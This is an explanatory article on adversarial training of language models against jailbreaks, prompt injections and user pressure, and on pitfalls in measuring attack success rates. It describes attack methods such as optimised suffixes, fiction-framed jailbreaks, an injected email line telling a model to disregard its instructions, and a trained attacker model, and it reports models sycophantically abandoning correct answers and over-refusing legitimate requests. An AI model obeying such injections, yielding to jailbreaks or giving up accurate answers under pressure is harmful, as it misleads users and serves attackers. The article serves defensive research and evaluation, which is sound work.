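# How much known attacks still work on language models trained to resist them

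## What is adversarial training, and what is an attack family?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests and answers accurately. People soon find inputs that make the finished model fail in one of these areas. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on inputs built to make it fail, with the correct behaviour as the target. The model then normally fails less often on those inputs. The failures that an attack can still cause after this training make up the model's residual vulnerability.

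### Three ways to make a model fail

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to reproduce the lyrics of copyrighted songs. The model refuses when a user asks for the lyrics, but when the user asks for a short play in which a character sings the whole song, the model writes it out. The user is the attacker, and the model should refuse or write the play without the lyrics. Jailbreaks can also produce much more harmful content. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer OpenAI, deals with jailbreaks on self-harm, illicit advice, and biological, chemical and cyber risks.

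A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that should have no authority over it. The injection is direct when the user types it to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when it is in material the model reads on someone's behalf, such as a web page or a document. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example of an indirect injection. An application uses a model to answer, yes or no, whether an incoming email is trying to sell something. The email is a sales pitch, and its last line is an instruction to disregard the model's instructions and output "no". The model should still answer "yes". The attacker is the sender, who never talks to the model, while the user and the developer are both innocent.

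The third failure, giving in to user pressure, can happen without an attacker. User pressure is doubt, insistence, claimed authority or a false suggestion that pushes a model towards a wrong answer. For example, a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and the model correctly answers 100 degrees Celsius. The user replies that a chemistry teacher said 90, and the model apologises and agrees. The user may be testing the model or may have misremembered, but the answer is wrong either way. The tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Correct behaviour is harder to define here than in the other two cases, because the user is sometimes right. A good model changes its answer when the correction is sound and keeps it otherwise.

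These differences matter for training. A model that refused every request would be immune to jailbreaks, so a developer who trains only against jailbreaks can make a model safer by making it refuse more. That does not work for injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that stops work when it finds a suspicious email has blocked the attacker but also failed the user; it has to ignore the injected line and still use the rest of the email. Refusal doesn't help against user pressure either, since a person who asked for a boiling point should get one. Over-refusal, which means refusing or abandoning legitimate requests because they resemble attacks, should therefore count against a model in every case.

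### Attack families

An attack family is a set of attacks that share one technique. Examples include nonsense suffixes optimised by a search program, arguments meant to persuade the model, and false claims of authority. Such claims can appear in an injected document as easily as in a user's message.

How broadly to define a family is a choice that the prompts themselves don't determine. For example, a prompt might try to persuade a model by saying that leading experts endorse the request. If every sentence is rewritten but the appeal to experts remains, the prompt is still in the same family by the definition above, since the technique has not changed. If the appeal to experts is replaced with an appeal to old friendship, the new prompt is in the same family when the family is defined as "persuasion" but not when it is defined as "appeals to expertise".

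Researchers define attack families differently. For He and colleagues, a family is a strategy, meaning the way in which an injection overrides the user's instruction. Telling the model that its task is already complete is one strategy, however it is worded, and they warn that training on thousands of rewordings may repair only one weakness. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, define families much more narrowly. They attacked Laya, a small open model that reads a text and picks one option from a list, without writing anything. Their catalogue treats five commands to choose a given option as one family, which defences may train on. It treats five new wordings of such commands as a separate, held-out family, which the defender uses only for testing. Grouped by strategy, all ten would belong to one family.

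How attacks are grouped into families changes what a result appears to show. Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on the first set of commands, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on items the model gets right without an attack. ASR here is the share of those items on which the attacker's option wins. On three held-out families of sentences (the new wordings, imitation model replies and claims that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer), the rate fell by 30 points from about 34%. On hidden and look-alike characters, where an attack succeeds if the model loses the right answer, it fell by about 2 points from 35%. Going by the labels, training on one family protected the model against three others. But Khan and P conclude that the protection carried over because the attacks share a surface form, a sentence in the text that names an option. If all such sentences count as one family, the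 defence worked within that family and hardly at all outside it.

### The worst input in an allowed set

Adversarial training came to language models from image recognition, where it has an exact statement. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

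The input is $x$, say a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from $S$, the set of allowed changes. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer on the altered input $x+\delta$ gets worse, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of that largest loss over examples drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of cases the model should handle (in practice, a training sample from it). The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that make this average as small as possible.

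In practice, for each batch of images, the program attacks the current model, computes the loss on the altered images, and updates the weights to lower that loss. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent as the attack. The program computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back inside the allowed set if it has left, and repeats.

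For small changes to an image, $S$ is easy to define. Mądry and colleagues include every change that alters no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The changed images all look like the original to a person, so the correct label stays the same. If the loss is low everywhere in $S$, then no change in $S$ can fool the network, including changes that nobody has thought of yet.

This depends on the attack finding something close to the true worst case, and on training succeeding in lowering the loss. There is decent evidence for the first, since restarting the search from 100,000 random points around a single image led to very similar losses each time. Results for the second were mixed. Under the strongest attack tested, the best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, but the best one for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, kept only 46%. Adversarial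 training can therefore leave many errors under attack even when the allowed changes are precisely defined.

For language, even defining $S$ is difficult. Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, since no word is one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker who may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ strings to choose from. Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar meaning. Adding "not" to a question can reverse its correct answer, while a complete rewrite can leave the answer unchanged. The attacker also need not start from any particular text. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of attacks and defences, notes that image attacks are bounded and preserve meaning, whereas attacks on language models may use any input.

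Researchers instead let the attack define the allowed set. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) takes the maximum over a search space that depends on which attacks the developer uses. The formula stays the same, but its guarantee is much weaker, because a low loss now means only that the model resists what this attack method can find. For user pressure, wording alone cannot define the allowed set, because "You are wrong, it is 90" is an attack when the answer is 100 but a useful correction when the answer is 90.

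The training methods below differ mainly in what they put in place of the inner maximum.

### Attacks written in advance

The simplest substitute is a fixed list of attacks, so the attack set does not change as the model changes. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects the attacks, writes or generates a good response to each, and trains the model to make those responses more likely. For a jailbreak, the good response is a refusal or a safe answer. For user pressure, it is a reply that keeps the correct answer. The list should also contain conversations in which the user is right, or the model could learn never to change its answer. The training costs no more than ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the expense is in gathering the examples. Wallace and colleagues observe that such data sets are small enough for models to overfit to the attack patterns in them.

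StruQ applies adversarial training to prompt injections without requiring anyone to write attacks by hand. Chen and colleagues first give the application a fixed format. Reserved markers separate the trusted instruction from the untrusted data, and a filter deletes any copies of the markers from the data. A program then builds training examples from an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. It leaves half the examples unchanged. In a quarter, it appends an instruction from another example to the data. In the remaining quarter, it also inserts a fake answer before the new instruction, so that the original task looks finished. The model is always trained to answer the original instruction. Making the attacks takes almost no computation because the program only joins strings.

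In *SecAlign*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this kind of training raises the probability of the good response but does not directly lower the probability of the bad one. In a classifier with a handful of labels, doing the first nearly accomplishes the second. But a language model has so many possible outputs that making one more likely barely changes the probability of most others, including the one the attacker wants.

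SecAlign therefore trains on triples. In one of them the trusted instruction asks for a Python function, the data describe the task (decide whether a number is prime), and someone has added the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" to the data. The preferred response, $y_w$, is the function. The rejected response, $y_l$, is the statement that dinosaurs are extinct. For an injected input $x$, the training minimises

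$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad g(y)=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the probability of a response under the model in training and $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training, so $g(y)$ measures how much training has changed the probability of the response $y$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the margin counts. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the comparison with the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting too far. This is direct preference optimisation, a common method for fitting models to human preferences, except that nobody has to state a preference, because the rejected response is the correct answer to the injected question. On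 a model with 7 billion parameters, SecAlign lowered the average log probability of the rejected response to about −300, compared with −140 for StruQ, without reducing that of the preferred response.

Keeping two copies of the model nearly doubles the memory needed, so the team updated less than 0.5% of the weights and trained on four data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The attack set is still narrow, since nine in ten training attacks append the foreign instruction, the rest add the fake answer, and all of them are created before training starts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SecAlign uses a fixed attack as a loose substitute for the inner maximum, because optimising attacks during training would take hundreds of GPU-hours.

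### Attacks that follow the model

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), runs an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) during training. GCG takes a harmful request and a target string, typically the opening of a compliant answer. It then swaps tokens in the prompt, using the model's gradients to pick promising swaps, until the target becomes likely. One attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a standard data-centre GPU. R2D2 makes 500 updates with eight attacks in each, so running every attack from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

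R2D2 gets around this by never starting afresh. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks, and each update goes as follows. The program draws eight attacks from the pool and improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model. It then computes two losses on the improved attacks:

$$L_{\mathrm{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x_i), \qquad L_{\mathrm{away}} = -\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\bigr)$$

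The toward loss makes a fixed refusal more likely in reply to the attack $x_i$, and the away loss makes the attacker's target string $t_i$ less likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful, since without something like it a model can start refusing everything. The program updates the weights to reduce the sum of the three losses, and after every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. The attack set is the strings that GCG can reach in a few steps from the pool. Training helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

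Adversarial training can take less compute if the attack changes embeddings instead of text. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model first turns each token, and unlike text, it can be changed in small steps. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attack a model by adjusting the embeddings of a harmful prompt in ten steps, each in a direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, while staying within a fixed distance of the originals. They then train the model on the altered embeddings, with toward, away and usefulness losses much like those of R2D2. By their count, R2D2 required 299 times as many passes through the network.

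This continuous adversarial training restores the simple allowed set used for images, a small ball around each input. But the altered embeddings in the ball generally match no words that anyone could type, and a real jailbreak with an added suffix lies outside it. Whether training inside the ball helps against real prompts is thus an empirical question, and Xhonneux and colleagues report that it does for several text attacks. Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation. They prove, for a much simplified network that solves linear regression problems, that a bound on the error under attack falls as the radius of the training ball grows. This result is only suggestive for full-sized models. A variant named MixAT adds some attacks in real text, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) puts its running time close to that of the embedding methods.

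Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, at four depths. The researchers reason that fine-tuning tends to suppress a harmful ability without removing it, and that inner layers represent text more abstractly, so an attack there may get closer to the ability itself. They mostly use targeted attacks, which push the model towards a specific harmful response, whereas untargeted attacks only push it away from the good response. Combined with embedding attacks, this took over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, so compute comparisons in this field depend on what is counted. The attack set is again a ball, now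 around internal states, and is even further from anything a user could write.

### A trained attacker

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses rather than being given good ones. A program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as search or email, because a developer can check a task's outcome far more easily than write out every correct step.

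The attacks can come from a second model, itself in training. OpenAI used such an attacker, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues describe a loop in which attacker and defender improve together:

1. The system picks a task for the defender, a place where an attacker could plausibly plant text (one tool result, say, or an unprotected file), and a goal such as leaking simulated private data.
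2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what happened, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defender resumes its task with the injection in place. The attacker earns its reward if the injection works, and the defender earns its own for resisting and finishing the task.
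5. Training updates both models, and the loop begins again.

The attack set is whatever the attacker has learned to write within the rules, and it changes as the defender improves. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to the inner maximum in real text. It also takes by far the most computation. OpenAI used about as much on it as on some of its largest reinforcement learning runs.

An attacker rewarded only for success may still settle on one strategy that works and keep rephrasing it, as He and colleagues found in two earlier systems of this kind. The defender then trains on thousands of attacks that use very few strategies. Another problem arises when the defender receives a single score for a whole task. The score does not show which step went wrong, and a model can raise it by giving up whenever the data look suspicious. To address these problems, He and colleagues reward the attacker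 for new strategies and give the defender feedback on individual tokens.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers have the same purpose as adversarial training and are often compared with it, but the method starts from harmful outputs and involves no search for attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) collect one set of texts in which a model produces harmful content, often with the user's request deleted, and another set of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Training then compares the new model's internal activations with those of a frozen original. It pushes the two apart on the harmful texts until they are unrelated (at right angles), and keeps them close on the ordinary texts. The aim is to disrupt the model's processing as soon as it begins a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

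This approach is attractive because the developer has to cover a set of bad outputs instead of an endless set of bad inputs. It works best where the output is bad in itself, but an injection that makes a model answer "no" about an email produces a word that is harmless on its own. There is also reason to doubt the strongest claims for the approach. Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on the embeddings succeeded 9.6% of the time against one protected model and 15.7% against another. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that a few simple changes to that type of attack raised the success rate to 100%. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals, which users of a chat service don't have, so the result is less informative about everyday jailbreaks than about how easily a defence can look stronger than it is.

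### Three questions to ask after training

Whatever the method, "the model resists attacks" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own test.

A tester can replay the attacks used in training to check whether they now fail. If most do, the training had an effect, but the result doesn't show whether the model has learned the right behaviour or only recognises particular sentences.

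**Do new attacks of the same family fail?** The tester keeps the technique and changes the instance. For example, SecAlign's training attacks include fake answers marked off by one set of separators, and its tests use fake answers with separators absent from training. The answer depends on where the tester draws the family's boundary and how well a few examples cover it. Khan and P used at most five templates in each family of injected sentences, and they caution that their scores describe those templates, not the whole family.

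To check whether attacks from other families also fail, the tester uses a technique that played no part in training or in any design decision. Optimised suffixes are such a family for SecAlign, which trained only on simple hand-made patterns, and persuasion would be one for a model trained on optimised suffixes.

At each of these levels, attacks can be static or adaptive. A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the model under test. An adaptive attacker repeatedly rewrites or optimises the attack based on how the trained model responds. A model can pass all three tests on static attacks and still fail the second test against an adaptive attacker, even if the attacker uses no new attack family.

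## How is the weakness that remains after training measured?

Researchers usually report the weakness that remains after training as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked items, on which the attacker succeeds. An item is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular harmful request or a wrong answer to a particular question. The rate depends not only on the model but also on what counts as an attempt, which items are in the denominator, who judges the result and how many tries the attacker gets.

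### Attempts and items

Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of ten goals, and six of the fifty attempts succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 12%. ASR per goal counts a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds, so it is 60% if the six successes fall on six different goals and 20% if they fall on two. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that jailbreak papers normally report the share of goals achieved, although the term "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks.

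The denominator matters most when a model can fail without any attack. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Users then insist on a wrong answer to each question, and the model abandons 20 of its correct answers, leaving 60. One tester counts all 40 wrong answers and reports 40%. Another counts only the 20 lost answers and reports 20% of all questions, or 25% of the questions the model first got right. The 25% is usually the most informative, because it leaves out questions the model had already got wrong before users pushed back.

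But training can change that denominator. If the adversarially trained version gets only 70 questions right before the pressure and loses 14 of them, its ASR is 20%. That looks better than 25%, but the model ends with 56 correct answers instead of 60. A tester can avoid this problem by using only items that both versions get right without an attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) did this for reward models, which score the answers of other language models. It dropped every prompt on which any of the compared models already preferred a bad answer, then tested all the models on the same 100 of the remaining prompts. The drawback is that these prompts are easier than the ones it dropped.

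A successful attack also shows a weakness only if the request is one the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if a model complied.

Their general argument is that two success rates are comparable only under a shared threat model. They use the term to cover what counts as success, which goals the attacker has and in what proportions, and the conditions of the attack, such as access and resources. Without a shared threat model, they say, comparing two rates is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The argument applies fully to claims that training has made a model safer. It doesn't apply when a tester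 only wants to show that a failure exists, since one example is enough. For an adaptive attack, the tester should hold the attacker's method and budget constant rather than the text of the prompts, because the attacker will write different prompts for the trained model.

### Repeated tries

If an item has a chance $p$ of failing on each independent try, its chance of failing at least once in $N$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 2% for every item, about 64% of items fail at least once in 50 tries, since $1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$. If instead 2% of items always fail and the rest never do, only 2% fail however many tries each gets. A test with one try per item gives an average failure rate of 2% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a persistent attacker would succeed on most items or almost none.

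When item $i$ has its own chance $p_i$, the rate over $K$ items is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N$$

For a given average chance, this is highest when all items are equally weak. Putting the average into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true value.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, and drew 49 responses to each request under each setting. Some settings had a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. The average chance that a single response would be harmful stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response among the 49 rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of a harmful response for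 many requests, but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above it, and over 49 tries a small chance can add up to a large one.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$ it follows that

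$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx 1-C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ come from the fitted curve. The share of items still holding out shrinks as a power of the number of tries. If $\alpha$ were 0.4, each tenfold increase in tries would leave about 40% of the previous holdouts.

The researchers tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success per try, was off by 12.04 points. It goes wrong when successes are rare. If an attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding per try, there is a 61% probability that all 100 tries will fail. The simpler method then predicts that the attack will never succeed, although it almost certainly would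 at least once in 1,000 tries.

The forecast assumes that tries are independent, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. It also assumes that attacks on every item eventually succeed, so it cannot exactly describe the system in which 98% of items are safe.

Some comparisons between attacks are doubtful because the attacks got unequal numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss one in which an attack that varies a model's sampling settings scored 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, the suffix search described earlier. But the 89% came from the best of 392 responses per request, and the 31% from a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. They also sent a different set of requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded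 at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 tries each, had reported 88% for the best on that model and less than 60% for most. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a jailbreak tested with 50 tries should at least do better than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

Which of two attacks scores higher can depend on how many tries each gets. Feng and colleagues found that, on one try against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals worked less well than a trained suffix generator, but by the fifteenth try it worked better. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared a nested science-fiction story with an attack that keeps rewording the request, both against the small open model Vicuna-7B. The story scored 32% with one response, and rewording scored 64% with up to 25. When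 each attack got up to five responses, the story scored 66% and rewording 16%. Rewording also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

An attacker can vary an attack's settings as well as repeat it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure, with three different instructions to the rewriting model. On Mistral-7B, another small open model, the best instruction worked for 69% of 100 requests, but at least one of the three worked for 88%. For an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then asks in cipher, the success rate averaged 16% over 36 settings and reached 81% with the best one, and at least one setting worked for every request.

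Maple and colleagues propose reporting the mean, the best and the union. That seems right, but a union over 36 settings also gives the attack 36 tries, so rerunning the best setting might have produced some of the same rise. The same caveat applies to a best-of-34 score, which counts an item as lost if any of 34 attempts works.

### Judges

The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Suppose the true success rate is $a$, the judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes. The reported rate is then, on average,

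$$t\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. This is a particular worry for adversarial training, which changes how a model responds. A judge checked only on the original model's responses may make different errors on the trained model's.

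Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses with three judges. A keyword judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the second judge was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that followed a written rubric. When the attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, its success rate was 96.0% under the keyword judge, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword judge and last under the rubric. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

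The science-fiction story scored 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric, so the rubric isn't simply stricter. Nobody had checked the rubric judge against human labels for these responses either, so 2.7% may not be the true rate.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks weakest. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models. Under a rule-based judge that looked for refusal phrases, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest attack success rate, at 40.8%. Under a language model that judged the content, its rate was 18.4%, and Mistral-7B had the highest, at 62.0%. The rule-based judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so it counted 49 refusals that Llama-3.1-8B had written with curly ones as successful attacks, which added almost 20 points to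 the model's rate. The content judge's figures depend heavily on what counts as success. Mistral-7B's 62.0% includes partial compliance with heavy caveats, and without it the rate is 8.8%. Neither judge had been properly compared with human labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human raters. Its sample is 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, taken from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain repetition. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22% (the paper prints this percentage the wrong way round, but its counts and its description of the ratings agree). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges could still be useful on ordinary output, because the sample leaves out everything the first judge considered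 safe, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But a reported success rate counts the flagged responses as successes, so errors among them matter most.

A judge's errors accumulate over repeated tries, so an attacker who keeps the highest-scoring of many responses is partly selecting for the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it will report at least one success on 39.5% of items after 50 tries, even if the attack never works.

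Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%. Repetition therefore exposed real failures that a single refusal would have hidden, but by this last estimate there were fewer than half as many as the keyword judge counted.

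### Before and after training

If training lowers an attack's success rate (ASR) from 80% to 20%, the absolute reduction is 60 percentage points and the relative reduction is 75%. A fall from 4% to 1% is also a 75% relative reduction, but an absolute reduction of only 3 points. The absolute reduction is the drop in the share of test items on which the attack succeeds, and the relative reduction is that drop as a fraction of the original rate. Readers can calculate both if a paper reports the ASR before and after training.

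Both figures can change greatly with the attack budget. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever, a model that ranks passages by their relevance to a query, to resist crude edits such as misspellings and swapped words. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage to try to make it rank first. In a small search, with at most 128 steps and 64 variants per step, training cut ASR from 72.16% to 9.28%, a relative reduction of 87%. In a larger search, with up to 512 steps and 256 variants per step, ASR fell only from 99.66% to 78.01%, a relative reduction of 22%.

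In the larger search, training made the attack take about four times as many steps, but most attempts still succeeded. The average attack took 263 steps on the trained model and 63 on the untrained one, even though the researchers counted each failed search as only 512 steps. The smaller search stopped so early that this delay looked like immunity.

A before-and-after comparison also needs a control, because extra training can change a model's behaviour even if it contains no attacks. The control should be a copy of the model that receives the same amount of extra training on similar material without the attacks. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time before training, 20% after adversarial training and 45% in the control. Extra training without attacks would then account for 15 points of the 40-point drop, and training on the attacks for the other 25. Tamber and colleagues come close to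 this design by comparing each hardened model with one trained on the same data without the adversarial part of the loss.

Ordinary training can have effects of this size. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using ready-made jailbreak templates. The templates succeeded on 50% of items after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference training and 90% after reinforcement learning. A developer who added adversarial examples at one of these stages and compared only the rates before and after would have confused the effect of those examples with the effect of the ordinary training.

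### Success by computation spent

Counting tries ignores how much computation each one takes, which can vary widely. One GCG step runs the model on 128 candidate suffixes and computes gradients, whereas a template needs only one response. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. For each limit on the number of queries, they plot the share of items broken against the average computation spent per item. The curve shows how much computation the attacker needs to break half the items.

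The study covers ten models and three attacks, allows up to ten queries per item, and repeats each test ten times. One comparison is between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version of it that had further safety training by reinforcement learning on harmful requests in ordinary language. The results below are for 200 items from HarmBench, with computation measured in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Items broken within ten queries | Computation to break half the items |
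|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% before, 83% after | 21.2 before, 24.5 after |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 98% before, 75% after | 31.3 before, 44.8 after |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 36% before, 67% after | not reached before, 189.0 after |

After training, breaking the model took less computation with optimised suffixes and more with the other two attacks. Against PAIR, the trained model resisted better than the original except when the attack used very little computation. A success rate measured at only one level of computation could therefore have shown either model to be more resistant.

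Measuring resistance by the computation an attack needs requires care when models differ in size. Among Qwen2.5 models, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the computation for a successful suffix attack about twentyfold, which Ehghaghi and colleagues take as strong protection. But the larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, so each query takes far more operations even if the model resists no better. For template attacks, the computation rose only 2.8-fold, and the success rate within ten queries fell only slightly, from 99% to 94%. "Not reached" means not reached within ten steps, while the GCG attack in the comparison with 392 responses ran for 500. The curves describe attacks that use little computation well, but they can't show how often attacks that use much more would succeed.

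### How certain is the rate?

Repeated tries on one item are not independent evidence about other items. If a tester tries each of 100 items 50 times and counts 100 failures in the 5,000 tries, the failure rate is 2%. Treating every try as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. But if all 100 failures come from two items that always fail, the tester has seen 2 failures in 100 items, and the interval is about 0.2% to 7%.

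The remedy is to cluster by item. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which a program draws items at random with replacement, keeps all of each item's tries together, and recomputes the rate. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Ehghaghi and colleagues resample whole items this way. To compare a model before and after training, the program should draw the same items for both versions, since some items are harder than others for any model.

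When a test records no failures, the bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty, because every resample also has a failure rate of zero. The upper end of a 95% interval can instead be calculated from the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the true failure rate is $p$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. No failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and no failures in 30 trials with a rate of up to about 10%.

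The trials must be independent, so 300 tries on six items don't qualify. They must also resemble the cases the claim is about. Zero failures in 300 static attacks is not evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

The same arithmetic applies to the side effects of a defence. Niloy and Rahaman tested three input filters on ten harmless prompts, and none of the filters blocked any. With so few prompts, the rule of three gives a slightly high upper limit, but the exact calculation still allows a true blocking rate of up to about 26%.

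### Normal accuracy and over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has a jailbreak ASR of zero, so a low ASR is evidence of a good defence only if the model still does its ordinary work. Niloy and Rahaman's most effective defence was an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them. Under the rule-based judge, it lowered the ASR by 40 percentage points on both models they tried, to 10% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 prompts per model. They did not measure how often the instruction made the models refuse harmless requests, so their results can't show how much of the drop came from general caution.

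Normal accuracy and over-refusal need separate tests. Standard tests of ability contain nothing that looks like an attack, so a model may keep its score on mathematics or general knowledge and still refuse a novelist's question about poisons. The over-refusal test should consist largely of legitimate requests that resemble the attacks used in training. For prompt injections, the tester should check whether the model still completes the user's task when an injection is present.

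A model can also resist an attack because it is not capable enough to understand it. Niloy and Rahaman's content judge had a separate label for responses in which the model failed to decode a disguised request. Such a response is harmless, but a more capable version of the model might decode the request and comply.

Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Tamber and colleagues' budget comparison, the hardened retriever averaged 57.2 on ordinary search tasks, compared with 57.0 for the control, so its resistance is hard to attribute to a general loss of ability.

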